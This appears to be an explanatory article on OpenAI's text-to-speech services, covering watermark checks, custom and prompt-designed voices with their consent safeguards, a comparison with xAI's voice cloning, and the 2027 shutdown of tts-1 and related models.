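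A watermark can help identify a file after it has left the app, but only if the audio had one originally. OpenAI's checking service accepts clips of up to 60 seconds, and a full-length request produces several minutes of speech, so a long narration has to be cut to an excerpt before it can be checked. OpenAI says cropping can weaken a watermark. Compression and added noise can also damage it, and OpenAI warns that the tool may miss the watermark in very short clips.

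The service can report that an audio file contains OpenAI's watermark, and sometimes which model made the file and when. It does not identify the customer or show whether the original app told its listeners that the voice was AI-generated, so a positive result would not reveal who broke the disclosure rule.

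## How did custom voices later enter the API?

OpenAI first let developers direct how a voice spoke, and about nine months later it announced that some of them could supply the voice themselves. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it added gpt-4o-mini-tts to the API on 20 March 2025. The model used the same speech endpoint as tts-1, but requests could now include written instructions on delivery. OpenAI said developers could direct aspects of speech including accent, emotional range, intonation, speed, tone, whispering and impressions. For example, a meditation app could have the coral voice whisper slowly, while a sports app could use the same voice for excited commentary.

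Developers still could not change the speaker, but they could adjust OpenAI's presets with text prompts, as described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's new voice AI models gpt-4o-transcribe let you add speech*. OpenAI said it monitored those voices. It had more reason to monitor them than tts-1's voices, because a model that performs impressions on request can drift further from its preset than one that accepts no style instructions.

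### Custom voices from recordings

On 15 December 2025, OpenAI opened custom voices to "eligible customers" as part of an update to its audio models. A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) suggested using them for customer support agents and brand avatars, and said that OpenAI limited access "to ensure safe use of this technology". The post's subtitle mentions "broader access", so a few customers probably had custom voices before December.

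A company first asks OpenAI's sales team for access. OpenAI's guide does not list the eligibility conditions. Once OpenAI approves the company, a Voices tab appears in its account, but the company still has to create each voice through the API. This requires two recordings of the same speaker, one for consent and one for the model to imitate.

In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker says they are "the owner of this voice" and consents to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model". The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. A successful upload returns a consent ID, which the company can use for several attempts with the same speaker.

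The reference sample sets the style as well as the sound of the new voice. OpenAI warns that the model copies tone, cadence, energy, pauses and habits, so a company that wants a calm phone agent should not submit a recording of a lively advertisement. It recommends recording in a quiet room, with a professional microphone seven to eight inches from the speaker.

OpenAI still limited the sample to 30 seconds in August 2026 but had raised the limit to 60 seconds by late October. For voices in GPT-Live, the sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, a third of the length OpenAI had advertised for Voice Engine. OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds.

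When the company submits the sample with the consent ID, OpenAI checks that both recordings come from the same person and rejects a mismatched speaker. It does not explain how the check works or how often it makes mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly rejects a genuine pair, the speaker only has to record again, but wrongly accepting a false pair lets someone read the consent sentence themselves and clone another person's voice.

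If the recordings pass, OpenAI returns an ID for the new voice. The developer puts it in the same field that accepted only preset names in 2023:

```
"voice": { "id": "voice_123abc" }
```

Each organization can create at most 20 voices from recordings, which is enough for a company with several brands but not for an app that lets thousands of users clone their own voices. The cap therefore has a similar effect to OpenAI's 2024 rule barring its preview partners from building such apps.

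OpenAI also refers customers to a Text-to-Speech Supplemental Agreement for further terms, so the published steps are not the full set of conditions. A June 2026 version of the guide does not link to the agreement. Voice creation is incompatible with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store a customer's data.

### The safeguards OpenAI had proposed in 2024

The consent recording closely resembles the consent check OpenAI called for in March 2024. Someone trying to clone a victim's voice cannot use an ordinary clip as the consent recording, because hardly anyone has a recording online of themselves reading OpenAI's consent sentence.

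However, the consent sentence is public and the same for everyone. An impostor could clone the victim's voice with another company's software and use the clone to make both the consent recording and the voice sample, so the two would match. OpenAI does not say in its guide whether it tests consent recordings for synthetic speech. Approval through the sales team offers some protection, because OpenAI knows which company is asking and may turn it down.

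The sentence also gives OpenAI permission but doesn't name the company that will use the voice or state a purpose or time limit. An actor who wants the terms the National Association of Voice Actors recommends would need a separate contract with that company.

It is less clear what became of the no-go voice list, which would have blocked voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI does not mention such a list in its guide to custom voices or in Salama's announcement. This is only weak evidence that it has none, because OpenAI could screen uploads without saying so, and describing the list publicly would help people look for gaps in it. OpenAI also appears to have much of the necessary technology, since it already compares the sample with the consent recording. A no-go list would compare the sample with recordings of prominent people.

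OpenAI also does not state in either place whether custom voices use Voice Engine or a successor. Salama refers only to "OpenAI's custom voice technology". The name and method suggest continuity. OpenAI had planned to sell Voice Engine under the name Custom Voices in March 2024, and the new service also works from a short sample and its transcript, although it now extracts the transcript automatically.

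Other details suggest that newer models, rather than Voice Engine, imitate the voices. Salama credits the speech models released that December with more natural tones and greater faithfulness to the original sample. If Voice Engine still produced the audio, a new speech model would be unlikely to make the clone more faithful. Customers can also use the same custom voice with several models, including GPT-Live. OpenAI may have built cloning into each of these models, but this is an inference.

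### Voices from a written description

On 16 October 2026, OpenAI let all API customers create a custom voice without a recording. With prompt-to-voice, a developer describes the voice in writing, for example as a woman in her fifties with a Scottish accent, a low pitch, a slightly hoarse texture and an unhurried pace. No speaker has to consent, because the developer doesn't submit anyone's voice.

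The developer can add a sample script of up to 2,000 characters to guide the result. Otherwise the service generates one from the description. It then saves the voice and returns an ID but no audio, so the developer has to start a GPT-Live session to hear it. OpenAI suggests changing one quality at a time and comparing the results on the same short passage. Each attempt creates another saved voice, and an organization can have up to 100.

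These voices work only in GPT-Live, whose models can listen and speak at the same time. The speech endpoint does not accept them, so they suit a phone agent better than a narrated article. Creating a voice is free, but a GPT-Live session costs $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of any other model it uses.

Developers must describe an adult voice and may not ask for an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also forbid customers from using prompt-to-voice to reproduce anyone's voice without that person's express consent and all necessary rights. The terms require customers to follow OpenAI's documentation as well. Together, the rules seem to prevent a developer from requesting a named actor's voice even if the actor has agreed.

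The ban on names removes the easiest way to request an imitation, but a developer could still describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and rasp. A written description is much less precise than a recording, so a close copy would be hard to produce, though an accidental resemblance is still possible. OpenAI generally protects API customers against claims that their output infringes someone's intellectual property, with several exceptions, but it excludes prompt-to-voice entirely. A developer therefore could not count on OpenAI to cover a claim like Bette Midler's over a described voice.

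### How xAI's terms compare

xAI gives many more customers access to cloning. They can create up to 30 voices free of charge in its web console, without the sales approval that OpenAI requires. xAI accepts clips of up to 120 seconds and recommends at least 90, because a longer clip captures more of the speaker's intonation. To create voices through the API, a customer needs an Enterprise plan.

| | OpenAI, from a recording | OpenAI, from a description | xAI, from a recording |
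|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create a voice | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers | Customers in the United States, except in Illinois |
| What they supply | A consent recording and a matching sample | A written description | An audio clip |
| Longest sample | 60 seconds | No sample | 120 seconds |
| Number of voices | 20 per organization | 100 per organization | 30 per team, or more by arrangement |

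xAI's API requires only the audio file to create a voice. Its guide to the feature does not mention a consent recording or a check of the speaker's identity. This does not show that xAI clones voices without asking for consent, since it could check in the console or require consent in its general terms. But OpenAI's procedure is easier for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI publishes the sentence a speaker must read and states that it rejects mismatched recordings.

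### The retirement of tts-1 and tts-1-hd

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down tts-1, tts-1-hd and gpt-4o-mini-tts on 6 January 2027. OpenAI still listed that date in mid-November. Digital Matters' *The OpenAI TTS Shutdown Is January 6* (2026) gave the same date on 2 December, but used information gathered in late October. There is no sign of a postponement. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but does not say whether this includes the speech models.

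Developers got 97 days' notice for the speech models, including tts-1. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for "specialized variants", unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The 97 days meet this policy only if OpenAI counts the speech models as specialized variants or invokes that exception. Its examples of variants include chat, coding and research models, but no speech models. OpenAI gave six months' notice for several other audio models, including gpt-realtime and the transcription model whisper-1.

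The suggested replacement is gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, a model for live voice applications that OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI warns that it does not work with the speech endpoint, so developers cannot just change the model name in their existing requests. A program that uses the Realtime API has to open a session, send the text, and collect the audio as it arrives in pieces, rather than send one request and receive one audio file.

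This is a small change for a company that already runs live voice agents, but a larger one for the many websites with read-aloud buttons. Digital Matters points out that a plugin built around a single request and file needs rewriting, and that its users may have to wait for an update or change provider. OpenAI has not listed the speech endpoint itself for shutdown, but all three model families in its text-to-speech guide are due to be shut down. The endpoint will then have no models to run unless OpenAI adds another.

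The replacement is also a reasoning model built for conversation, rather than a program that only reads text aloud. In its sample code, OpenAI has to instruct it to read the user's text "without adding commentary". Some developers chose the older models because those models read the text as written. Technology writer Jason Snell explains in Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) that he picked one of OpenAI's least advanced voices for an audio newsletter because most modern systems he considered sometimes left out, rewrote or invented text.

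Snell had been using the voice for only six months when OpenAI's email arrived. After a week of testing alternatives, he chose a new model from ElevenLabs, which costs him dollars a month instead of pennies. To catch mistakes, he now has software transcribe every recording and compare the transcript with the original article. Other publishers could use the same check with gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, though this would add a step for every file.

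Developers had already complained about missing words when OpenAI updated gpt-4o-mini-tts. Salama reported that the December 2025 version made about 35% fewer word errors on two standard benchmarks. But in *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that it cut off the ends of texts. Others said it ignored instructions or acted badly. The developer asked OpenAI to fix the fault or keep at least one stable model for speech that did not need to be live. Both reports can be right, because a model can make fewer word errors on average and still cut off the end of some recordings.

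Some of the objections concern the voices. Six Colors describes Listen Later, a former sponsor of the site, which turns saved articles into a podcast read by one of the retiring voices. Its customers have spent years listening to the voice they chose, and many are visually impaired. Snell and the service's founder worry about how these customers will react to the change. Neither gives figures on how many would mind, but the concern is plausible because someone who relies on speech to read may hear the same voice for hours every day.

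Developers who use nova may not get the same voice if they move to the Realtime API. The API has a slightly different set of presets, and even a voice with the same name may sound different when another model produces it. To clone nova as a custom voice from a recording, developers would need OpenAI's approval, and the actor behind nova would have to read the consent sentence.
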